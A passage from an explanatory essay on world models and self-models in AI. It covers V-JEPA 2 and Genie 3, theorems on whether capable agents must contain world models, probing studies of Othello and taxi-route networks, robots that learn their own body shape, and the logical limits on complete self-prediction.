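In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on robots. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict the codes of hidden parts of each clip. A slowly changing copy of the encoder supplied the target codes, which helped prevent collapse. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict the next code from the current one and a robot arm's movement. They used less than 62 hours of robot video for this stage, with no labels for the task or whether the robot had succeeded.

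To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program encodes it as z\* and looks for a sequence of movements a₁, …, a_T that minimises

distance = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z) − z\*‖,

where z is the code of the current scene and P is the model's prediction after T movements. It tries many random sequences, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and samples new ones near them. After a few rounds it carries out the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

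The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The arms reached target positions to within 4 cm, and they could grasp objects and put them down elsewhere without any training on those tasks. This is some of the best physical evidence that a model can work in new surroundings, though both laboratories still used tabletops and the same type of arm. The model could plan how to get the gripper around a cup, but people had to break the task of moving an object into stages by supplying two intermediate pictures and fixing in advance how many steps the program would spend on each.

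Assran and colleagues also connected the video encoder to a language model, and the combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. It is a small hybrid in the sense of the first premise, combining a specialist model that had learned only from images with a general-purpose one that could put the answers into words.

### Generated worlds

Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, takes the opposite approach and generates every image in full. A user describes a scene or supplies a picture, then moves through the resulting world while the program generates each new view from the earlier ones and the user's controls. Google opened a version to users in January 2026 as Project Genie. Most web videos don't record anyone's controls, so the first Genie learned its own set of controls. It sorted the changes between consecutive frames into a small set of "latent actions" and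 used these to steer its predictions. Someone still has to work out which real command, such as a signal to a motor, corresponds to each latent action.

Genie 3's main attraction is its range. Dreamer 4 models one game, but Genie 3 can produce a street or a walk through a painting by Seurat, and a robot could in principle train in thousands of such places. However, Mint reported that Project Genie runs for at most 60 seconds before its scenes start to degrade, and that anything out of view, such as the next aisle of a shop, doesn't exist until the user goes there. World Labs' program Marble avoids this by building the whole space in three dimensions at the start.

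According to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 also simulates the precise physics of objects poorly, and its only controls are camera movements and one general "interact" button. Such faults matter more to an agent in training than to a person looking around. In Oasis, an earlier generated version of Minecraft, large structures would fill in by themselves after a player placed a few blocks, so an agent trained there could wrongly learn that a few blocks are enough to build a wall.

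### LeCun's design and his case against language models

In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed a machine with six modules, one of which is a world model. Perception estimates the current state, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts where the actions will lead, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The designers fix part of the cost to represent basic drives, such as avoiding damage, and the machine learns the rest. The actor revises its proposal until the predicted cost is low. A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a "configurator" adjusts all the other modules to the task at hand. With repetition, the actor can learn to produce a good action immediately, without planning.

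The configurator does much the same job as the manager that Minsky wanted for his mixed systems, and it is the least developed part of the design. LeCun left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, people set the subgoals by choosing the intermediate pictures.

LeCun presents the design as an alternative to large language models (LLMs). "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. One argument for his view is that people can learn from much less experience than AI systems need. The article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, but a language model that has absorbed every book about driving can't drive. Self-driving cars use other kinds of AI, and after more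 than 200 million miles, Waymo's still make mistakes that a person would not.

Dreamer 4 provides some experimental support. Its makers also trained an agent to imitate players by starting from Gemma 3, a Google model that had learned from text and images, using far more data and computing power than Dreamer 4's video model. An agent that started from the video model imitated the players better, even before any practice in imagination. But Gemma 3 is a small model, and the video model had the advantage of learning from the same game.

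The case against LeCun rests mainly on what language models have since done. Transformer concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. A world model is supposed to make planning possible, and in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks without tools than the best classical planner. The tasks included a written list of every action's effects, so Gemini had to apply a world model but not learn one. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that predicting text can't lead to planning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes further, arguing that a network can compress so much text only by learning the principles behind it, so training a language model already amounts to "learning a world model". *Whether general-purpose models contain world models* examines the evidence for this.

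LeCun's claim is also getting harder to test, because developers now train language models on images and by reinforcement learning. If such a model succeeds, that might count against his claim or might show that text was not enough. For now, his view is most convincing for physical skills. In tasks done in text or code, language models handle much longer sequences of actions than any JEPA has been shown to handle.

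LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company wants models that predict the consequences of actions in abstract settings as well as physical ones, since many AI systems will have to work with legal documents or personnel systems instead of moving through rooms. Its first partner is Nabla, a health technology company. Medicine would be a demanding test because the effects of a treatment appear slowly and vary between patients, whereas the part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of actions was trained on four-second clips.

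### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued around 1990 that a robot often does not need a world model because the world is its own best model. The world is complete and always up to date, so a robot that senses it often enough can do without an internal copy that may be wrong. Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. For example, one layer steered the robot away from obstacles and another made it wander. No layer used a central map.

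The argument holds for fast control. In the grid, a robot with a sensor and a rule to turn away from obstacles would never touch the block, while a planner with an old map would run into it. In the Associated Press story that ABC News republished, Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, said that even balance depends on a general model somewhere in the nervous system, since people walk differently on a sore knee without thinking about it. Whether that counts against Brooks depends on how a world model is defined. A reflex may be well adapted to the body, but it doesn't predict the result of a step the person doesn't take, so it isn't a world model in the sense used here.

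The newer systems partly reflect this argument. Once trained, DreamerV3 reacts without looking ahead. V-JEPA 2 looks again after each movement, which prevents small errors in its model from adding up.

The objection fails in Go. The board hides nothing, so a player learns nothing new by looking at it more often, yet searching through possible continuations makes programs much stronger because it lets them consider positions that don't exist yet. A model is also necessary when a mistake would be irreversible. Oh uses the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. An observer assumes that there is a pool below, outside the picture, and can tell that the same dive without water would be a catastrophe, without anyone having to try it.

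## Whether general-purpose models contain world models

DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2 contain world models because their designers built them in. Nobody builds one into a language model, so if it has one, it formed as a by-product of training. People have to infer it from the model's behaviour or from the numbers inside it. Some researchers have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable system must have a world model, and others have looked for one in particular networks.

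The claim that a network "has a model" can mean several things. Researchers may be able to decode a fact, such as the position of a piece on a board, from the network's internal numbers even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether it does, they can change the numbers that encode the fact and check whether the output changes to match. The conjecture's second premise requires the network to predict correctly in situations unlike its training, which neither result guarantees.

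### The good regulator theorem

The oldest theoretical argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that engineers must build models, and that a brain must also form them to keep its owner alive efficiently.

Their theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, such as the weather outside a building. R is the regulator's response, such as a thermostat's choice to heat or cool. Together they determine the outcome Z, here the temperature of the room. A successful regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

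H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes spread out. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome 1. In the third, it tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always produces outcome 1 in the third state too, the entropy falls to zero.

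The same argument works in general. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the outcome that is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but choosing among them at random doesn't lower the entropy, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state. Its response is a function of the state, R = h(S), and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

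This is much less than most people mean by a model, because h can give the same response to every state. A flood barrier that stays raised may keep a town dry at every tide, and by this definition it is a model of the tides. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the system's exact state, so it doesn't have to infer the state, and it doesn't have to predict anything. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good results either, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F achieves it. Conant and Ashby conceded that a needlessly complicated regulator could do just as well without being a model.

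John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator first makes some observations and stores what it can, then receives its task. A courier who could be sent anywhere similarly needs something like a map rather than a single memorized route. Wentworth proves that if the possible tasks are varied enough, a regulator that makes the best possible decisions with the smallest possible memory has to store the probability of each state of the system, given what it observed. No real network meets these conditions exactly, but the proof shows that varied tasks are one thing that can force a system to have a model.

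In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting points, it and its surroundings stay within acceptable limits indefinitely, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates from its sensors. But the beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices, and they may be trivial. This lets the theorem cover simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model, but it also means we can't use the theorem to determine whether a language model has a useful one.

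### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gave a stronger result by proving that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent never acts at random and that its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences. A failure rate of δ means that, on every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

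The proof is a procedure for recovering the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and an experimenter wants to find out whether the robot's behaviour reflects this.

1. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Over 100 pushes, the door must open at most r times, or it must open more than r times. The robot commits itself to one alternative by its first action.
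2. With r = 50, a competent robot picks "more than 50", since the door will probably open about 70 times.
3. The experimenter raises r and repeats the question. At r = 90, "at most 90" is the better bet. The robot's choice switches near r = 70, where the two alternatives are about equally likely.
4. Dividing the switching point by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 0.7.

By repeating this for every state, action and result, the experimenter gets the whole table of probabilities p(s′ | s, a) without looking inside the robot. This table is the core of a world model in the classic definition.

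An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, this limit is about 0.065 if the agent is perfect and its goals have 101 subgoals. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the limit rises to about 0.2. Making the goals ten times as long brings it back to 0.065, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

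The formula gives a weaker guarantee for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand tries, the error limit for a perfect agent with the same 101 subgoals is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the accident is possible. A system that gives medical advice, for example, could meet it without having learned of an uncommon but dangerous side effect.

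An agent doesn't need a world model to achieve immediate goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at such goals even if no one can infer the probabilities of outcomes from its choices. It has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. This is probably why the theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's robots. But Richens and colleagues conclude that his approach can't produce a general agent without a world model forming in the process.

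They tested the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents violated the theorem's main assumption by failing completely on some goals at every goal length. Even so, the recovered models had low average errors, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. Average competence was enough in this small world, but a system that works with ordinary text is very different.

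### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the agent uses such a model to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, although it would never predict anything. In practice no table could be that large, so a real agent must produce its choices in some more compact way, which the theorem doesn't identify.

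The theorem also covers new goals only in a familiar world, and coping with a changed world takes more knowledge. Suppose a warning light in a factory and the pressure in a pipe always change together. An agent can pursue any goal in that factory without having learned whether the pressure controls the light or the light's circuit controls the pressure. But if an engineer disconnects the light, the agent must know which one controls the other to predict what the pressure will do. Richens and colleagues point to this gap by comparing their theorem with an earlier one, which showed that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. The conjecture's second premise requires this kind of model.

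*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world. In this version the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between two alternatives can achieve half the best possible success rate while its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model, whereas the original proof used goals with a huge number of them.

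The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. The goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can do no better than wander at random, and it may achieve a goal without detecting it. It only needs to calculate which alternative has better odds. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could perform perfectly without having learned the underlying world, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. For agents that see only part of their surroundings, including every robot and language model, the "world model" in the theorem could be a list of odds that is of little use for navigation.

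Applying either theorem to a language model also requires estimating δ by comparing the model with the best possible agent on a wide range of long goals. This is feasible in a world of 20 states but not in an office or a hospital.

### The Othello network

Text could plausibly teach a language model about the effects of actions, because so much of it describes them. Zhu points out that the same training covers several kinds of prediction, depending on the order of the text. A story that describes a situation and then what someone did trains the network to choose actions. A story that gives the action first trains it to predict results, and one that gives the results first trains it to infer their cause. Zhu concludes only that such training may produce an internal representation of the world.

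To check whether a model contains a world model, researchers need a world small enough that they know the right answer at every step. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. The researchers trained a small network with the same design as a language model on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games. The lists gave only the square for each move, so the network never saw a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and its top choice was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. It did nearly as well when the researchers removed all training games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so it can't have been relying on memorised games.

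Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a much smaller network, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a list of moves. The best probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because with enough training the probe may learn to calculate the board for itself. The researchers therefore also trained a probe on the activations of a network with random weights, and that probe's error rate was about 26%. This comparison showed that the board could be decoded from the trained network's activations as a result of the network's training.

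The next experiment tested whether the network used this information. The researchers adjusted the activations partway through a calculation until the probe indicated that one disc had changed colour. They then let the calculation finish and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network was not just recalling a similar game.

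Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that the network's activations recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a much simpler probe could decode this. The original probe had to be fairly complex because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. Simple probes had failed earlier because of the categories the researchers chose, which is a reason for caution when a probe finds nothing.

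The Othello network is the clearest example of a world model forming without anyone building it in. It is also a favourable case, because the training games used random legal moves and so covered many different positions. Most text records people's ordinary behaviour, which is much less varied.

### Taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues repeated part of the Othello work with a network trained on championship games. When they replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal moves, the network trained on random games continued almost perfectly, but the championship network failed immediately. The championship collection was also far smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lack of variety or of data did more harm.

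Most of their work concerned taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of intersections, then asked for routes between new pairs. Nearly all the routes were valid. A probe could also decode the taxi's current intersection at least about nine times out of ten. On these two tests, the networks appeared to have learned the city's street layout.

The researchers then reconstructed the map that the networks' directions implied. It contained streets that do not exist, some running at impossible angles or passing over other streets. The same problem appeared when the researchers forced detours by occasionally replacing a network's choice with another legal turn. Doing this at about 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to around two-thirds for the network trained on the shortest routes. A network trained on random walks through the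 city handled detours much better.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* also explains why simpler tests had missed this. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, because the streets ahead don't depend on how the taxi got there. The network trained on random walks scored 100% on this test when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared longer continuations. Even the best network had learned which turns were legal without fully learning that different routes can lead to the same place.

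The taxi networks therefore contained decodable information about their location but had no map that worked in new situations. If an agent with the grid model described in *What a world model is and how one is learned* found a road closed, it would change one entry and search for another route. The taxi networks either had no such entry or did not use it.

### Orbits

Physics is a harder test, because a good theory explains far more than the observations that led to it. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately, but Newton's law of gravity also explained falling objects, tides and the planets' pull on one another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

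Researchers trained a network on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits extremely accurately. They then trained it a little further on a different task, predicting the force acting on a planet. If the network had worked out orbits from forces, it should have needed few examples to do this well, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Such a program should find, when given the true forces, that force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance. When given the network's predictions, it produced a complicated formula that made no physical sense, and the formula was different for each sample of solar systems.

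This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the underlying law, but weaker evidence about what the network contained. An orbit around one sun is an ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse without computing any force. The network might also have represented the force in a form that a little more training could not reveal, much as the first Othello probes tested for the wrong categories. A more direct test would add a body that disturbs the orbits and check whether the predictions fail.

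The 2025 study also returned to Othello and found a likely reason for such failures. Networks often confused different boards that allowed the same legal next moves. Training on the next step does little to teach a network to tell such boards apart, even if the games will soon diverge, because the difference doesn't help it predict the next move. This resembles Richens and colleagues' result that agents with one-step goals can be perfect without a world model. Training on longer tasks should do more to make a network keep track of the whole situation.

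### Whether the failures persist in current models

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks were small, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. A 2026 language model has been trained on descriptions of Manhattan, text maps and the law of gravity. It has also had reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, for which the theorem would lead us to expect a more accurate world model. We therefore can't assume that it fails in the same ways as the small networks.

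However, a model that can state a law may not use it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested several general language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, by giving them some of the forces in a solar system and asking for the rest. These models could all have stated Newton's law of gravitation, but the formulas that best fitted their answers did not match it. A person who wasn't told that the numbers were gravitational forces might do no better, so the test partly measures whether a model recognises the problem.

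The best evidence on newer models comes from the planning tests of Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer planning tasks when random strings replaced all the names, whereas the taxi network lost a third of its valid routes after a few unexpected turns. Gemini must have used the stated effects of actions, even with new vocabulary, because the random names gave it no other information to plan with. But the rules were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that Gemini has formed a coherent model of anything from its training.

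Researchers could find out by running the detour test on a current model in a real city, without tools, and comparing well-documented streets with obscure ones. If the model has a coherent map, a closed road should barely affect its performance on either kind of street, provided it can find ordinary routes there. If it has mostly absorbed common directions, it should do much worse after a closure, as the taxi networks did.

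In ordinary use, an agent would probably call a mapping program, and that specialist program would contain the world model. The second premise allows this because it only requires the combined system to have a model somewhere. This works where people have already built and maintained a good specialist program. Elsewhere, the agent has to learn how its surroundings work by acting in them, as in the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark results are in *How a machine revises what it knows*.

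## What a self-model is and how complete one can be

A robot that reaches for a cup and misses may have misjudged the cup's position or the length of its own arm. To tell which, it needs a model of itself as well as a model of its surroundings. The conjecture's third premise is that a merged system would have a self-model it could use this way. Some robots have had simple self-models since 2006, but logic limits how much any machine can predict about itself.

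### Minsky's definition

In *Matter, Mind and Models*, Minsky (1965) called one thing a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer questions of interest about the second. A street map, for example, is a good model of a city for a driver but a poor one for a plumber. Minsky insisted on including the observer because without one, people argue about which features of the city are "essential".

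A machine has a self-model if it can use some part of itself to answer questions about the whole. For a simple question, such as how tall it is, the machine consults the model directly. For a broad question, such as what kind of thing it is, Minsky thought the machine would have to describe the model itself, which requires a model of that model. He used this idea to explain why people believe that mind and body are separate. In his account, people's self-models have two loosely connected parts, one physical and one psychological, and people report that division when asked what they are. He admitted that he could not say in detail how the levels of models would fit together.

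By this definition, a self-model can be excellent for some questions and useless for others. For example, a file of all a language model's weights describes the network completely. Anyone who runs a copy can find out how the original would reply to a given prompt, apart from any random choices. But almost nobody could read the billions of numbers in the file and tell whether to trust the model's answers about kidney disease.

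### Body, skill and internal processing

A machine may have a model of its body, of its knowledge and skill, or of its internal processing. A body model covers the machine's shape and how it moves. A model of knowledge and skill covers what the machine can do and how often it is right, and a hybrid needs one to decide which of its parts should answer a question. A model of internal processing covers the steps that led to a particular result. MYCIN had a small one, a running list of the rules in use, which let the program answer WHY questions but didn't record how often those rules were right.

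Minsky expected any highly intelligent creature to have a special model of its own problem-solving. To plan, a machine has to break a problem into parts and divide its effort among them, so it must represent its own goals and resources. He doubted that a machine could usefully merge this model with its model of simple physical objects.

In *The Self* (2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky extended the argument to people, who he thought need many models of themselves. He compared this to finding out why a car won't start. A stuck key calls for a model of mechanical parts, a missing spark for one of electrical circuits, and an empty tank for one of fuel and combustion. Each model gives wrong answers outside its range, so a person has to know when to switch. Likewise, a machine with a perfect model of its arm may be unable to judge how good its medical advice is.

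Language models can also describe themselves by repeating what their training text says about such systems. Where that text is right, the description is a self-model by Minsky's definition, but it doesn't update when the system changes. For example, if an engineer disconnects a model's search tool, the model will still say it can search the web if it is only reciting its training text. Researchers can therefore test a self-description by changing the system and checking whether the description changes too, as some experiments in *How well language models know themselves* do.

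A self-model also isn't consciousness, since a program can answer questions about itself whether or not it has experiences. The roboticist Hod Lipson calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though Columbia Engineering also quotes him calling his robot's version "trivial compared to that of humans". Minsky expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about consciousness as people are. He thought the strength of a machine's conviction on the subject would be evidence only about its model of itself.

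### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson, then all at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that inferred the layout of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, and two sensors measured how far its main body tilted. Its program worked as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records the tilt.
2. The program searches for body plans that would explain the readings so far, and keeps 15 candidates. Each is a small simulation of a robot with its limbs joined in a particular way.
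3. The program tries out possible movements on all the candidates and picks the one for which their predicted readings differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program uses the new reading to improve the candidates.
5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate candidate, searches in simulation for a way of walking, and has the robot carry it out.

Step 3 reduces the number of movements the robot needs to make. Suppose one candidate model has a long left leg and another has a short one. If both predict that the robot will tilt 5 degrees when it raises its right leg, raising that leg won't help to choose between them. If they predict tilts of 5 and 20 degrees when it raises its left leg, a reading of 18 would count strongly against the model that predicted 5.

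The researchers compared this method with two others that used random movements, and ran each 30 times. All three used 16 movements and a similar amount of computation. After a robot had learned its shape, the researchers removed part of a leg, and the program had to estimate the remaining length, which was 9.7 cm.

| Method | Runs that found how the limbs connect | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
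|---|---|---|
| All movements random, modelling afterwards | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements, modelling after each | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| Movements chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |

Choosing informative movements helped, but the program still got its body plan wrong in more than half of the runs, even though its designers had already specified that the body was a flat arrangement of eight limbs. After the damage, the program could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, so it could not have discovered an extra joint.

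The robot could not compare its candidates with its true shape, but it could compare them with one another. Across the 30 runs, the candidates tended to disagree more when they were less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.43, so the researchers used disagreement to pick the run to trust. The signal was only moderately reliable, but it gave the robot some indication of when its candidates might be wrong, which NELL lacked when it classified computer files as baked goods. The robot's tilt sensors then served as a verifier.

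The program used the chosen model to generate 30 ways of walking. These mostly moved the real robot forward, whereas random movements did not. The distances differed somewhat from the predictions, probably because of friction and because the robot could tip either way from some symmetrical postures. After the leg broke, the revised model led to a new gait that compensated for the damage.

Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trial movements to recover. A planetary rover can't safely make that many, since it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

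A robot can also recover without a self-model, by adjusting how it acts until its performance improves. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) credits this approach with excellent results on well-defined tasks. But such methods often assume that the damaged robot moves much as it did in simulation before the damage, whereas self-modelling can handle very large changes if the robot collects enough data. The tradeoff is the same as in the grid with a blocked square, except that here the agent changes.

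### Learning a body from pictures

Lipson's group later moved to Columbia University and replaced the hand-designed simulations with neural networks. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021; published in *Science Robotics* in 2022) argued that models of how a robot moves usually predict only limited aspects of its body, such as the position of its hand. The group's new model covered the whole body, but it relied on five calibrated depth cameras.

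In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one ordinary camera. It took 12,000 small pictures of an arm with four joints as the arm moved through its range. The researchers trained a network that takes the joint angles and a point in space, and estimates whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera could see it there. Their program combined the estimates for many points into a predicted silhouette, compared it with the real one, and adjusted the network.

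The program moved the arm by searching for joint angles that would put the predicted tip at the target. The arm could follow a spiral and avoid obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied. When they replaced one link with a bent one, the predicted silhouettes stopped matching the pictures, which revealed the damage. Further training on new pictures corrected the model. The model took up 333 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

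The designers had built in how the first two joints turn the arm, so the method did not start entirely from nothing. The arms were also black and blue against a plain background. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) reproduced the original results, then added blur and noise to the pictures, which made the model's predictions much worse. The original method picked out the arm by colour, which failed against a cluttered background. They report that cleaning up the pictures and using a trained network to find the robot restored most of the accuracy.

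Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their model against flat pictures and had not measured the arm in three dimensions. Chen and Tan (2026) point out in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that matching pictures doesn't prove a model is accurate. They added a few measurements of the arm's tip, which their program used to work out the position and direction of each joint's axis. On a real arm with six joints, the median error in the tip's predicted position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model.

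A robot that shares a room with others has to work out which body is its own before it can learn that body's shape. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this without labels showing which body was the robot's. The training relied on the fact that a robot's joint angles should match one of the bodies in a picture taken at the same moment, but are unlikely to match any body in a picture from another time. The network picked the right body 99.7% of the time beside a person and 99.5% of the time beside an identical robot in simulation. On the same two tests, GPT-5.5 scored 43% and 62%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63% and 59%, where guessing would give about 50%. These results show that a model can discuss robots fluently and still be unable to match a set of joint angles to a body, though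 the two general-purpose models had no training on the task and might be able to learn it.

The robot then used its own silhouettes to learn a three-dimensional model of itself, and touched a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the robot's silhouette with the other body's in 10% of the training data, the self-model began to include a faint shape around the other body, and when they swapped half of the data, the model was useless. The model covered only the robot's shape, not its weight or balance, so the robot needed outside support when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

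### The objection from infinite regress

These robots' models leave out the computer that runs them. A complete self-model would have to include it, which raises an old objection. A perfectly detailed map of a country, spread out on the ground inside that country, would have to show itself, and the small map on it would have to show a smaller one, without end. A complete self-model that is part of the machine would seem to need a model of itself in the same way, and no finite machine has room for an endless series of models.

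Theories of the mind that put a little man inside the head to see and decide face a similar regress. Minsky quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that we could then ask who sees and decides inside the little man's head. The regress is easier to avoid with a self-model, which doesn't have to see or decide anything. The rest of the machine can consult it as a driver consults a map.

Minsky gave two replies to the regress of models. The inner model can be much simpler than the machine, and the model inside that one can be empty. This is enough for practical purposes, but it gives up on completeness. His other reply was that even a complete description involves no paradox. An instruction in English shows how this can work:

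Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will print exactly the text above, including the quoted part. The quotation describes only the first half of the text, so it doesn't contain a smaller copy of itself. The instruction rebuilds the second half by using the quotation again. Programmers have written self-printing programs like this in many languages.

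The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem. Let Q be any task that a computer can carry out on a program's text and some further input y. Then there is a program e that, given y, carries out Q on its own text and y. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any program t, let d(t) be the program "given y, run t on the pair (t, y)".
2. Let a be the program that, given a pair (t, y), carries out Q on d(t) and y.
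3. Let e be d(a). Given y, e runs a on the pair (a, y). By step 2, this carries out Q on d(a) and y, and d(a) is e itself.

If Q is "print the program's text", e prints itself. Q could also be "find the longest rule in the program" or "calculate what the program would do if the patient were pregnant". Minsky made the same point about Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical theory. A Turing machine can print a full description of itself and still carry out any other computation, including working out what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

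However, a description of the program doesn't record everything the program is doing. If a machine tried to record each step as it happened, the recording would take further steps that it would also have to record, and Minsky observed that it would never get past the first step. But given enough memory, it can examine every detail of a saved earlier state.

### Why complete self-prediction is impossible

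Lipson said in 2025 that "there is no limit" for anyone who can picture their own future, according to Columbia Engineering. In fact there is one, though it hardly affects a robot arm. Suppose that an engineer has written a perfect predictor. Given any program that answers yes or no, it always works out correctly which answer the program will give. Another engineer can then write a contrary program that does the following:

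1. It obtains its own text, which Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It runs the predictor on that text.
3. It gives the opposite answer.

If the predictor's result is "yes", the program answers "no", and vice versa. The only other possibility is that the predictor never produces a result. Either way, the predictor isn't perfect, and improving it won't make it perfect, because the contrary program can use the improved version.

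The program's behaviour isn't mysterious. An outsider who knows what the predictor says can easily tell what the program will do, provided that the program doesn't get to see this second prediction. The limit applies to predictions that a system can consult before it acts. (Löb's theorem, a related limit on what a system can prove about its own proofs, comes up in *Whether a system's improvements to itself can build on one another*.)

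A system that corrects itself can make its own predictions false, much as a deliberately contrary system would. Suppose that the medical adviser MYCIN, joined to a language model, predicts that it will overlook a patient's pregnancy. If it then adds a check and catches the pregnancy, its prediction was false. The conjecture needs self-models to make such corrections possible, so some of their predictions ought to fail.

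Predictions of overall error rates can still come true. Suppose that a system makes mistakes in 20% of cases when it expects none, and takes more care the more mistakes it expects, so that

actual error rate = 0.2 × (1 − p),

where p is the rate it predicts. If it predicts 20%, it will take enough care to bring the rate down to 16%, and the prediction will be wrong. But if it predicts one sixth, or about 16.7%, the actual rate will also be one sixth. Some such value always exists if the actual rate changes smoothly with the predicted one. The contrary program has none because its answer jumps from one extreme to the other.

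### What partial self-models can do

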